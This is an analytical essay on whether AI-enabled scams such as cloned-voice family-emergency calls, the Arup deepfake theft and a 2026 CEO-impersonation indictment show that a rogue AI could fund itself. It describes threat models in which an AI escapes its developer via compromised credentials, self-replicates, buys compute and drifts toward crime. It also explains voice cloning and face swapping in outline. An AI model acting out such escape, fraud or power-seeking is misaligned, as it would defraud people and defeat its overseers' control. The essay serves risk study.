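# AI-enabled fraud and impersonation scams as evidence that AI could acquire resources on its own

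## What autonomous resource acquisition means and why fraud is offered as evidence for it

Autonomous resource acquisition means an AI system getting money, computing power or people's help by its own actions, with no human partner directing it. The idea matters mostly in the study of rogue AI, which is AI that acts outside the control of any person or organisation. A rogue AI would need money to operate, so anyone who describes one has to explain how it would get that money.

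Fraud is offered as one piece of evidence that AI could acquire resources on its own because criminals already use AI to take money from strangers. They copy a relative's voice, fake a video of a chief executive, or have a language model (an AI system trained to produce text, which can hold a conversation and, with added software, take actions) write the messages that win a victim's trust. If software now does the deceiving, perhaps an AI with no criminal behind it could support itself in the same way. However, fraud also involves many tasks other than deception, and so far people have done much of that work.

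### Why a rogue AI would need an income

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, and it does nothing until a computer runs it. The developer normally pays for the compute, meaning the hardware and running time needed to train or run a model. A copy outside the developer's control has to run on somebody else's machines, which it must either rent or use without permission. It will probably also need an email address, a phone number and a login with a cloud provider. Some of these cost money, and some require proof of identity.

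Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, put the financial side of this into an inequality. Their subject is agents: language models connected to tools such as a browser, a messaging account or a payment account, which take many steps towards a goal. Over a given period, an agent pays its own way when

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

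An agent can fund itself when the revenue it can expect covers the costs of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and redoing failed work. Whoever hosts the agent can still switch off the machine, however much money the agent holds, so Qu and colleagues place self-funding at only the second of four levels of independence. At the third, an agent copies itself to new machines faster than anyone takes the copies down, and at the fourth it also revises its own methods and code as conditions change. In April 2026 they wrote that fully self-sovereign agents did not yet exist.

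*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, describes a "power-seeking agent" that escapes its developer and accumulates compute, labour, finance, energy and physical infrastructure. In the paper's hypothetical case, an AI inside a large laboratory first obtains extra compute through requests that look legitimate. It then uses compromised credentials to copy itself to outside cloud servers, and pays for more servers with cryptocurrency earned honestly from bug bounties, the rewards that companies offer for reports of security flaws. The threat model does not specifically require fraud, and an AI might also fund itself through freelance work or trading.

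### Where the idea comes from

The idea that AI could acquire resources on its own has its theoretical root in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis (2012), which holds that some subgoals are useful for achieving almost any final goal. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) includes acquiring resources among those subgoals, along with self-preservation and resisting interference. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) imagined an AI with "cognitive superpowers". Two of them, manipulating human psychology and quickly generating vast wealth, are relevant to fraud.

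Holden Karnofsky recounts that list in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, and then argues that the danger does not depend on superpowers. Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do, and no more. He borrows estimates suggesting that the computing power used to train such a system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. Those copies could earn money and rent or buy more hardware. They could also use deception, threats or sincere promises to recruit human allies, who would rent servers and property under their own names. Karnofsky addresses only whether AIs could do this, and explicitly leaves aside why they would want to.

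*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a study from the evaluation organisation METR, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a cluster of four abilities. The system can make money, "for example through freelance work or cybercrime", turn money or other resources into more computing power, install itself on new machines and improve itself there, and recognise when a strategy is failing and try another. The study left escape from the developer off the list because somebody might leak or steal the model's files, in which case the AI would not need to escape on its own.

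They then gave four agents, built on the GPT-4 and Claude models of the day, twelve tasks that they judged easier than the full feat. One task resembled fraud. The agent had to get a real, consenting student's university password with a phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving up a login. The agent they describe in most detail researched a different person with the same name, built an unconvincing login page, and failed to open a web-hosting account, at one provider because of a security check. None of the four agents set up a working Bitcoin wallet either.

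These results are obsolete as a measure of present ability. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents completing programming tasks that would take people weeks. The definition has lasted better, and other developers have adapted it. Anthropic's version, quoted in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), lists "deceiving humans" alongside accumulating resources.

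There is still little direct evidence that AI could carry out the whole process of acquiring resources on its own. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and graded the quality of the evidence for eight properties relevant to loss of control. They graded persuasion "weakly plausible" and autonomous replication "speculative", the lowest grade, because the only two studies of replication had conflicting results. These grades describe the evidence and are not probabilities. They also judged that none of the studies gave strong reason to expect its results to hold in the real world.

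Fraud is appealing as evidence partly because real victims, who did not volunteer for an experiment, lose actual money. Unlike a laboratory test, however, a fraud does not show clearly which part the AI did.

### The argument from fraud

The pieces of the argument come from different places. Kinniment and colleagues name cybercrime as a source of income, and Qu and colleagues point to the existing use of language models for phishing and social engineering. Put together, it runs as follows:

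1. AI-made deception takes money from people and companies.
2. In these frauds the AI supplies the decisive ability.
3. An AI without human partners could supply everything else that the fraud requires.
4. The proceeds would cover what the AI needs.
5. Therefore an AI could acquire resources on its own, by fraud.

The first premise is well supported. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, cites documented cases of executives authorising transfers of millions to fraudsters and of ordinary people sending smaller sums to impostors posing as a loved one. It also warns that systematic data on how often this happens, and how much harm it does, are limited. A few solid cases are still enough to support the premise as stated.

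"Decisive" in the second premise can mean two things. The weaker reading is that the fraud would have failed, or earned less, without the AI. This is a claim about uplift, which is how much more a criminal achieves with AI than without it. The stronger reading is that the AI did the difficult part and the rest was routine. A gang might pick a wealthy widow, learn her grandson's name, find a recording of his voice, time the call for when he is on a flight, and have a bank account ready. The cloned voice may well persuade her to pay, which would satisfy the weaker reading. But the gang did difficult work itself, so the example doesn't support the stronger reading, which the argument needs for the third premise to look easy.

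The argument depends mostly on that third premise, because someone has to own the account that receives the money. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of AI agents that trade and pay, points out that the rules on identity and money laundering assume a human account holder. Qu and colleagues reply, in effect, that a cryptocurrency wallet needs only a cryptographic key, and that some sellers of AI services and computing already accept cryptocurrency. Both observations are correct, but how far cryptocurrency lets an AI do without a human account holder is an empirical question. The question applies as much to honest income as to stolen income, since an AI freelancer also has to be paid.

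In the third premise, "without human partners" rules out a person who runs the scheme and uses the AI for some of the work. The AI could still have people's help, which the definition above counts as a resource. If it tricked someone into passing on money, or hired someone to do so, it would still be acting on its own because it would be giving the directions. Karnofsky's human allies also fit this description, at least at the start.

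Whether the fourth premise holds depends on which AI one has in mind. Running one copy of a modest model on a rented server costs little, but Karnofsky's scenario involves hundreds of millions of copies. Fraud might therefore bring in enough money for an AI to survive but far too little for it to threaten anyone. People also disagree about whether the AI would need only the competence of an ordinary criminal or much more.

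If the argument fails, its conclusion about fraud loses its support, but the AI might still earn a living in some other way.

### Ability, inclination and who is acting

Whether an AI *could* do this is a separate question from whether one *would*, and researchers now usually keep the two apart. The conclusion concerns only the first. When the models refused to take part in the phishing task, Kinniment and colleagues overwrote the refusals and let the run continue, because they were testing ability rather than inclination. The run described above had ten such refusals, about 6 per cent of the agent's actions. Uuk and colleagues also distinguish capabilities from propensities. METR asks separately what agents can do and whether they would attempt harm, and for the second question it looks for agents that acquire or use resources they were not meant to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*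 adds that loss of control also requires people to deploy the system somewhere that gives it the access and opportunity to cause harm.

Reports of fraud are evidence almost entirely about what AI can do, because the intent to steal comes from the criminal. Even a large number of thefts using cloned voices would be almost no evidence about whether an AI acting on its own would try to steal.

Qu and colleagues suggest how an AI agent might become inclined towards crime without anybody intending it. An agent told to maximise revenue over a long period may discover that illicit work pays better than legal work, and gradually shift towards it. They add that training an agent to respect legal and ethical limits would make this less likely but would not rule it out. This is a conjecture about future agents, and the frauds on record are not evidence for or against it, because the people running them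 had chosen crime from the outset.

In AI-enabled fraud the AI is a criminal's tool, whereas in autonomous resource acquisition it is the actor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers scams in its chapter on criminal uses of AI content and rogue systems in a separate chapter on loss of control. A rough test is whether the scam continues without the person. If the scammer is arrested and the messages stop, the AI was a tool, but if it goes on finding victims, collecting money and paying for its servers, it has become the actor, whoever first switched it on.

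Intermediate cases are harder to classify. Someone might tell an agent to "make money" and then stop paying attention, so the agent pursues a goal a person chose, but without anyone directing its work. Such a system would count as acquiring resources autonomously for as long as it ran unattended, and it would be better evidence of what a rogue AI could do than voice-cloning scams run by gangs.

### The main frauds and their stages

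Most of the examples come from four kinds of fraud, including business email compromise and family-emergency calls. In business email compromise, someone poses as an executive, supplier or lawyer to get a company to send money. Fraudsters can now back up the email with a deepfake, which is video, image or sound made or altered by AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. The best-known case is the 2024 theft of $25 million from the engineering firm Arup through a transfer in Hong Kong. Complex Systems' *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, a podcast episode on the business side of AI-assisted crime, mentions this case. In a family-emergency call, the caller pretends to be a relative in trouble who needs money at once. Voice cloning, which generates new speech in a particular person's voice from a recorded sample, makes the pretence far more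 convincing.

An investment scam sells a stake in something worthless or nonexistent, often through a website that displays invented profits. In a romance-baiting scam, the fraudster builds a friendship or romance with the victim over weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from this trade for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Much of the trade operates from scam compounds, which are guarded sites, mostly in Southeast Asia, where many workers, often trafficked, run the scams. The workers use language models, but crime syndicates own and manage the business.

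Gressel and colleagues divide a romance-baiting scam into the hook (selecting and first contacting victims), the line (building trust) and the sinker (taking the money). These stages also fit the other frauds reasonably well, though a family-emergency call goes through all three in minutes. An AI that has to fund itself from the proceeds must then complete two more stages, for a total of five.

*Contact* means finding and reaching someone who has money and might part with it. *Trust* means getting that person to believe they are dealing with a relative, a director or a lover. AI's contribution is easiest to see at this stage, which is also the one news reports dwell on. *Payment* means getting the victim to send the money, perhaps after a bank clerk has questioned the transaction.

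The next stage is *receipt and laundering*. The money has to reach an account and then move on before the bank freezes it. Criminals often use money mules, people whose accounts receive and pass on stolen money. Opening a new account at a bank or exchange usually requires passing an identity check.

The last stage is *conversion into compute*. An ordinary fraudster is finished once the money is safe to spend, but an AI still has to find a seller of computing that will take its money and let it keep an account. Records of human fraud therefore contain little about this step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, reproduces results from the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did well on tasks related to obtaining compute. But the report also found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required for access to a cloud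 provider's machines.

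## How AI imitates a voice or a face, and how often people are fooled

In a family-emergency call, scammers usually use AI for a few seconds of a relative's voice. Sharon Brightwell, an American, received such a call in July 2025. *When Your Clone Calls* (Šlerka, 2026) recounts that her phone displayed her daughter's number and that she heard her daughter's voice, stammering that she had just hit a pregnant woman with her car. A man then came on the line, said he was the daughter's lawyer, and told Brightwell that bail would cost $15,000. She withdrew the money in cash, and the lawyer's "assistant" came and collected it in a box.

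### Cloning a voice

Cloning a voice starts with a recording of the person, often from a video posted online. An encoder, which is a neural network trained on many voices, reduces the recording to a list of numbers describing how the speaker sounds, regardless of what they say. A second network, the decoder, generates new speech that fits this description. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains that the decoder can work from written text (text-to-speech) or from a recording of somebody else (voice conversion). Voice conversion keeps the other person's words and delivery and changes only the voice.

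Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a description of this kind, 192 numbers long, to find people who sound alike. They compared two speakers' lists, $u$ and $v$, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction. Across the 220 speakers, the result for each speaker and their closest match among the others averaged about 0.6.

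*Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) dates voice conversion to some 65 years before today's deepfakes. Newer systems can copy a voice that was absent from their training data, using seconds or minutes of sound. Press reports often put the minimum at three seconds, as does Arshad (2026) in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*. Notebookcheck's *The cloned voice on the phone*, an article from August 2026, traces that number to a Microsoft system that worked from clean studio recordings and a survey by the security firm McAfee, which never published its method. A few seconds may produce a recognisable likeness, but Notebookcheck estimates that a clone needs ten to sixty seconds of clean, connected speech to stay convincing through a whole call.

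Voice-cloning tools are cheap, with ElevenLabs priced at $5 a month according to Barrington and colleagues. Arshad reports that when the magazine Consumer Reports examined six cloning products in March 2025, four let its researchers copy a voice from public audio after they ticked a box confirming they had the right to.

### Prepared clips and live imitation

The simplest way to use a cloned voice is to prepare a clip and play it into the call. The fraudster can regenerate the clip until it sounds right, but can't use it to answer questions. Family-emergency scams get around this by having the "relative" speak briefly, in distress, before a "lawyer" or "police officer" takes the phone. Kamil Malinka, who studies deepfakes at Brno University of Technology, told Šlerka that attackers use text-to-speech almost exclusively and prepare the recording beforehand.

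Live imitation usually means voice conversion. A person talks to the victim, answers questions and cries when necessary, while software changes the sound of the voice. Delay used to reveal the conversion, because the software has to receive some speech before it can convert any. According to Notebookcheck, the company Koe AI measured delays of about 20 to 190 milliseconds for three conversion systems on an ordinary desktop processor. A mobile connection already adds 100 to 200 milliseconds, so a listener would struggle to notice the fastest system's delay. Malinka is more cautious about quality, which these measurements don't cover. In February 2026 he expected that good live conversion would take about three more years to become commonly available.

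Voice conversion helps a criminal more than it would help an AI working alone, because it needs a person to speak. Text-to-speech needs only text, which a language model can write during the call.

### Swapping a face

Face swapping also relies on an encoder and a decoder. In one common design, software finds and aligns the face in each frame of a video. A single encoder learns to describe the pose and expression of two people, and a separate decoder for each person learns to draw only that person's face. To swap the faces, the software encodes a frame of the first person and uses the second person's decoder to draw the second person's face with the first person's expression. It then blends the new face into the original frame.

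*Is this real?*, a study of how people and machines judge deepfakes, describes another common method, in which one network generates images and a second classifies them as real or generated. Both improve over repeated rounds. Software can also change only the lip movements of a face to match a fake soundtrack, so nobody has to perform in front of a camera.

Live video is harder to fake than a prepared clip because, at thirty frames a second, the software has only about 33 milliseconds for each frame and the attacker can't redo a bad one. Systems trained mostly on frontal pictures make errors when a face is in profile, and a quick turn of the head or a hand in front of the mouth can make the swapped face slip. Even so, Malinka says attackers already have video tools that let them respond to a victim during a call, and he considers live video further along than live voice. An unscripted question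 can still expose an impostor who doesn't know the answer.

### What listeners and viewers can detect

Barrington and colleagues tested separately whether a voice clone sounds like a particular person and whether it sounds human. They used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 speakers from two short recordings each. In the first test, 304 listeners, who had not been told that some voices were AI-generated, heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same person" about 80 per cent of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the median listener answered "same person" only 11 per cent of the time.

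In the second test, another 300 listeners knew they were listening for AI voices and heard two examples of each kind beforehand. They correctly identified 60.8 per cent of the clones and 67.4 per cent of the real voices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, got a result closer to pure guessing. Their 50 British listeners, who also knew that some voices were artificial, judged 58 per cent of clones and 62 per cent of real voices to be human. To separate the ability to tell the difference from a habit of answering "human", they calculated

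$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of human voices that a listener calls human, $F$ is the share of AI voices that the listener calls human, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A listener who cannot tell the two apart scores 0. The average for clones was 0.10, which did not differ significantly from 0. The average for AI voices that did not copy anyone was 1.30, so a copy of a real person was much harder to detect than an invented voice. The average scores in Barrington and colleagues' second test give a value of roughly 0.7. Part of the gap between the two studies may come from how Lavan and colleagues prepared their clips. They cloned each voice from about four minutes of audio, then removed breaths and other noises from the real and fake clips alike, which took away cues that listeners use.

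The largest recent study suggests that people have become more suspicious without becoming more accurate. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online game with clips from 138 speech systems. Players knew the task and saw the right answer after every clip. They identified 71.2 per cent of the fakes, against 72.9 per cent in a 2021 version of the game, while their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent. The average for fakes also includes many older systems. For commercial services, which a fraudster would be likely to use, accuracy was 61.3 per cent, almost exactly what Barrington and colleagues found. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells such a service.)

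Results far outside this range usually reflect how the researchers set up the test. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played the openings of scam calls to 22 people, who got only 37.5 per cent right. The researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so a score below 50 per cent does not necessarily mean that people did worse than guessing. By contrast, the 31 hearing participants in *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) were right about 90 per cent of the time when only the sound was fake. They were judging audiovisual clips, so the picture may have helped.

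How well people detect fake faces depends heavily on the material. Barrington and colleagues summarise earlier work in which people did no better than chance on AI-generated head shots and only slightly better on some videos of people talking, but were more than 80 per cent accurate on fabricated political speeches. In June 2026, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues reported in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* that people performed above chance on both faces and voices, but skill with one did not carry over to the other. Tests with pictures and finished recordings are also weak evidence about live video calls, where the software makes more mistakes and the viewer has other things to pay attention to.

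### Why a real call is different

Scammers don't warn their victims to listen for a fake, so Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2024) hid the purpose of their experiment in *Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition*. They told 31 people in the Czech Republic that they were testing the usability of voice messages. Each participant received five WhatsApp messages from a narrator, each with three statements about a country, and had to find the false statement. One of the five messages used a clone of the narrator's voice. The researchers had asked participants to mention anything unusual, but reported that only one person (3.2 per cent) detected the clone. In an earlier report of the experiment, *Assessing the Human Ability to Recognize Synthetic Speech in Ordinary Conversation*, Prudký, Firc and Malinka (2023) wrote that nobody reacted to the clone, but that 83.9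 per cent identified it once they knew it was there.

The clone was mediocre, with an average rating of 3 out of 5 from twelve specialists. Most participants could hear the difference but did not act on it because they were thinking about the quiz. This is the best evidence that ordinary detection tests understate deception, though it comes from 31 people who had nothing at stake and so had less reason to be suspicious than someone asked for $15,000.

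*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, an experiment with about 1,000 people, found that warnings matter for video too: people who received one were much more likely to think a deepfake video was fake. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, found no significant overall effect from varying the instructions and emotional priming given to 47 listeners. However, those listeners had already been asked to locate synthetic speech, so the experiment does not show what happens when people have no reason to look for it.

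Another open question is whether a mother would detect a clone of her daughter's voice more reliably than a stranger would. She knows how her daughter speaks, but she also has a strong reason to believe what she hears. Hope McVean of Lancaster University, writing for the security research centre CREST, describes a preliminary study in which 120 people identified 63 per cent of AI clips imitating Donald Trump and about 73 per cent of those imitating Linus Sebastian, a less widely known celebrity. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which listeners recognised a clone of a professor they knew in only 37 per cent of cases. Neither study involved close relatives, but *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) simulated scam calls between seven pairs of relatives or friends, using both a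 cloned voice and a trusted caller's number. The combination was highly persuasive, but 14 participants are too few to estimate how often people would be fooled.

A false caller ID can deceive people even without a cloned voice. Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019), in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, made test calls without warning to 3,000 people at a university and found that a falsified number significantly increased the chance that someone would reveal a Social Security number. What the caller asks for also matters. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, presented 4,100 American adults with recordings or transcripts of scam calls. Up to 36 per cent said they would or might comply when the call involved a relative in distress, compared with 16.5 per cent across all the scams. These are survey answers,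 and people may behave differently on a real call.

Laboratory tests may overstate the danger in other ways. Barrington and colleagues used clips that averaged about five seconds, and their listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 56.7 per cent for scripted speech and 76.7 per cent for unscripted speech, although the researchers could not fully separate the effect of spontaneity from that of length. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. A real target can also hang up and ring the relative, which participants in a listening test cannot do. These error rates therefore don't measure how often calls would end in a payment. News reports don't either, because they mostly describe people who paid.

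### What the machine did and what people did

In Brightwell's case, AI probably produced only the daughter's short plea. A man played the lawyer, negotiated the payment and arranged the handover, and another person went to collect the cash. Šlerka presents the voice as a deepfake but cites no recording or forensic test of it.

Arshad describes another case in which a person did most of the work. In May 2026 a man telephoned Deborah Del Mastro, in Martinez, California, and said that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. He played a clip of what sounded like her daughter crying and apologising, then cut it off. Over the next five hours he directed Del Mastro, telling her when to leave the house and not to speak to anyone, while she wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. She discovered the fraud when she rang her daughter, who had been at work all along. If the clip was a clone,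 AI supplied a few seconds of audio and the man did the rest.

Those seconds may still have been decisive in the weaker sense, if they made her believe him. But similar calls have worked without a cloned voice. Šlerka notes that in older versions, someone claiming to be a friend of the grandchild or a police officer did the talking. In July 2026, an 80-year-old woman in Kühlungsborn, Germany, believed she was speaking to her daughter and went to fetch money for €30,000 in bail, until she happened to meet her grandson. The police said the voice closely resembled the daughter's. According to Notebookcheck, nobody checked whether it was a clone, so the caller may have been a woman who sounded similar, helped by a frightening story.

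A conversational voice model could perhaps play the lawyer as well, which would leave the problem of collecting the money. Brightwell's $15,000 was in a box, so someone had to pick it up. Del Mastro's wire transfers needed no courier, but they did need a recipient in Mexico.

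## The 2024 Arup theft and later impersonations of executives

Companies pay by bank transfer, so a fraudster who impersonates an executive needs no courier, and one employee may be able to send millions. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent thieves HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. He had doubted the first message he received. If the call changed his mind, the theft strongly supports the second premise of the argument from fraud, that AI supplies the decisive ability.

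However, business email compromise worked for years with nothing more than emails and phone calls. The question is how much the fake video added.

### What happened at Arup

In mid-January, the finance employee received a message that appeared to come from Arup's chief financial officer in Britain, saying the company needed to carry out a secret transaction. He then joined a video conference with people he took to be the finance chief and other Arup staff, and received instructions to make 15 transfers to five bank accounts, which he did over about a week. The South China Morning Post article *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* attributes this account to the police.

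In *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, Prakash (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside and paid. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office in Britain. All the money was gone by the time the police received a report on 29 January.

That February, Baron Chan, an acting senior superintendent in the Hong Kong police, told reporters that the call had several participants and that all of them except the victim were impersonations, the news site HKFP reported. The fraudsters had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube and used deepfake technology to copy them. They had recorded the fake video in advance, and it involved no dialogue with the employee, so they must have run the meeting in a way that left little room for questions.

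In May Arup confirmed that the thieves had used fake voices and images, and said that none of its internal systems had been compromised. The thieves apparently didn't need to break into anything, because an authorised employee made the payments.

Published accounts differ on how many people on the call were fake. Ed Holmes, a lawyer at Stewarts, describes a conference with several people, "including one" who used deepfake technology to look like the finance chief. Chan's statement that everyone else was an impersonation deserves more weight because Chan was closer to the investigation. Both could be right if some of the impostors were real people, perhaps with their cameras off, but nobody has said so.

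The dates also don't quite match. Prakash writes that a week passed between the first contact and the company investigating, but the message came in mid-January and the police report on the 29th, a gap of up to two weeks. Either "mid-January" is loose or some days passed before anyone told the police. A delay would have given the thieves more time to move the money.

The police had made no arrests by early February 2024. Holmes reported none in May, when Prakash wrote that the police were still investigating. None of these accounts mentions any recovered money. They also lack the thieves' own version of events, so any description of how the thieves divided the work is partly a guess.

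### Who did each part

The table follows the theft through the five stages set out earlier.

| Stage | What happened | What AI did | What people did, or probably did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | A message in the finance chief's name reached a finance employee | Nothing reported | Chose the employee and wrote the message |
| Trust | A video conference with fake colleagues | Produced the voices and faces | Collected the footage, planned the call and played the recording |
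| Payment | 15 transfers in about a week | Delivered instructions through the fake executives | The deceived employee sent the money |
| Receipt and laundering | Five Hong Kong bank accounts received it | Nothing reported | Obtained the accounts and moved the money on |
| Conversion into compute | No sign that this happened | Nothing | Human thieves had no need of it |

It's very unlikely that an AI ran the Arup theft by itself, mainly because of when it happened. A few months earlier, the agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested had failed to open a web-hosting account. A language model might have helped to write the first message, but a person could have written it just as easily.

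AI agents have improved enormously since the 2024 theft, and one could plausibly now write the message and order the video. The table covers only that theft, so it doesn't show the limits of what AI can do in late 2026. But someone also had to control five bank accounts in Hong Kong before the first transfer, and better video would not have helped with that.

### Fake video or an old confidence trick?

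The fake video may have overcome the employee's scepticism, since he doubted the message, then joined the video call, then paid. But the evidence that he changed his mind this way presumably comes from the employee himself, and someone who has just sent away HK$200 million has good reason to stress how real the fakes looked. We also don't know what he would have done without the video. A phone call from a competent mimic might have been enough.

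The competing explanation is that an old confidence trick, now with video added, got past weak payment controls. Fox News' *Israel says con men stole millions from global companies* describes suspects accused of phoning European companies, posing as senior executives and ordering large transfers. It says this "Fake-CEO scam" cost about $1.8 billion worldwide over two years. The Algemeiner's *Fake CEO Scammers Indicted in Israel*, which appears to cover the same case, reports that prosecutors accused four people of using fake email accounts and forged documents to take about $10 million from five European companies, an average of $2 million each. Neither report mentions AI.

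Fraudsters impersonated people on video even before deepfakes. The BBC reported in 2019 that a group had posed as the French defence minister Jean-Yves Le Drian to ask wealthy people for secret ransom money. On video calls, one of them sat in a dim office wearing a silicone mask of the minister's face. The group took tens of millions of euros.

There is less evidence that Arup's controls were weak. Holmes suggests that some kind of two-step verification of payment instructions might have prevented the loss, and each of the fifteen transfers was a chance for someone else to ask what the money was for. But Arup declined to give details while the police were investigating, so outsiders don't know what approvals the transfers needed or whether anyone else saw them. Holmes admits that the finer details are unclear. People infer that the controls were weak from the loss itself, which is reasonable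 but a little circular.

I think these readings compete less than they appear to, because of the job the call did.

An employee who gets a strange message is supposed to check it with someone he knows. The Arup employee accepted a video meeting full of familiar faces as confirmation, but the thieves who sent the message had also arranged the meeting and faked the video. Calling the finance chief on a number from the company directory would have exposed the fraud however good the video was, and contact with head office eventually did expose it.

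AI may therefore have been decisive at Arup in the weaker sense of uplift, but the case doesn't show that AI did the difficult part. The thieves didn't need AI to impose the secrecy that kept the employee from consulting colleagues, and nothing suggests that they used it to obtain the bank accounts that received the money.

### The New York indictment of November 2026

The Arup case was a single theft by unknown people. A much larger case, with named defendants, became public on 5 November 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. Prosecutors allege that the three men and others stole more than $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. Police arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain and Sheetrit in Britain between June and September, and extradition requests were pending when prosecutors announced the charges. The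 details below are also allegations, which no court has yet tested.

The group approached thousands of companies, often through their accounting departments, according to *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. An employee would receive an email in the chief executive's name asking for help with a confidential transaction. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that some messages came through electronic signature services such as DocuSign. The group then used AI to imitate the chief executive's voice, and sometimes face, on a phone or video call.

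The fake chief executive told the employee to contact a lawyer at a large international firm who was supposedly working on the same deal. The lawyer, also an impostor, was usually the one who eventually told the employee to pay. Like the extra colleagues on the Arup call, the lawyer gave an employee who doubted the chief executive a second person confirming the story.

It is unclear whether AI was used for the lawyers' voices. WCBM's *3 Men Charged in Alleged $129M Scheme to Impersonate CEOs With Superintelligence* (2026), which closely follows the prosecutors' announcement, first describes the technology as imitating both executives and lawyers. But its step-by-step account mentions the technology only for the chief executive's calls, then adds that the group also impersonated the lawyers. Soall allegedly posed mainly as British lawyers and worked from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer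 Call". An employee who had never met the lawyer wouldn't notice a wrong voice, so an ordinary actor could have played the lawyer without AI.

The script included wording meant to discourage employees from discussing the matter with colleagues, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). As at Arup, secrecy kept the employee from consulting the people most likely to spot the fraud.

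Prosecutors allege that Hazan and Sheetrit laundered the proceeds. *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme* (Li, 2026) reports that the money went to accounts in at least nine countries, including the United States, Portugal, Singapore and China, and that the group then converted it into cryptocurrency and divided it. Hazan allegedly boasted that he had laundered money since 1994, including more than $400 million in the previous three years. The boast may be false, but if prosecutors are right about the roles, specialist launderers handled the part of the fraud that an AI would find hardest to do alone.

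### What "super intelligence" means in the charges

The US Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), calls the technology "super intelligence", or "SI", and never "artificial intelligence". In AI research, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that exceeds human ability in almost every field, so a reader could easily conclude that the defendants had extraordinary technology.

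The explanation is an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). It directed federal departments and agencies to use "superintelligence" or "SI" instead, although some still say AI (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). News organisations mostly changed the term back. In Greig's *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (2026), for example, US Attorney Jamie McDonald talks about artificial intelligence.

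The alleged fraud also began in 2024, well before the order. Voice-cloning software was already cheap by 2025, and the announcement contains no evidence of a more advanced tool, although McDonald called the technology "groundbreaking".

Bot Mutiny notes that the announcement names no product and doesn't explain how the imitation worked. Readers can't tell whether the group played recordings or changed a speaker's voice live. The phrase "voice and/or image" also leaves it unclear how many calls included a fake face. The charges are good evidence that investigators believe AI impersonation was part of a large fraud, but weak evidence of how much of the $129 million depended on it.

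### How often the method worked

The New York case does give a rough idea of scale, which Arup can't. The announcement lists losses for six companies:

| Company | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
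| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

Bot Mutiny adds these up to about $31.9 million, so roughly three quarters of the alleged total is not broken down. The six losses average $5.3 million. If the other victims lost about the same on average, then

$$\frac{\$129 \text{ million}}{\$5.3 \text{ million}} \approx 24$$

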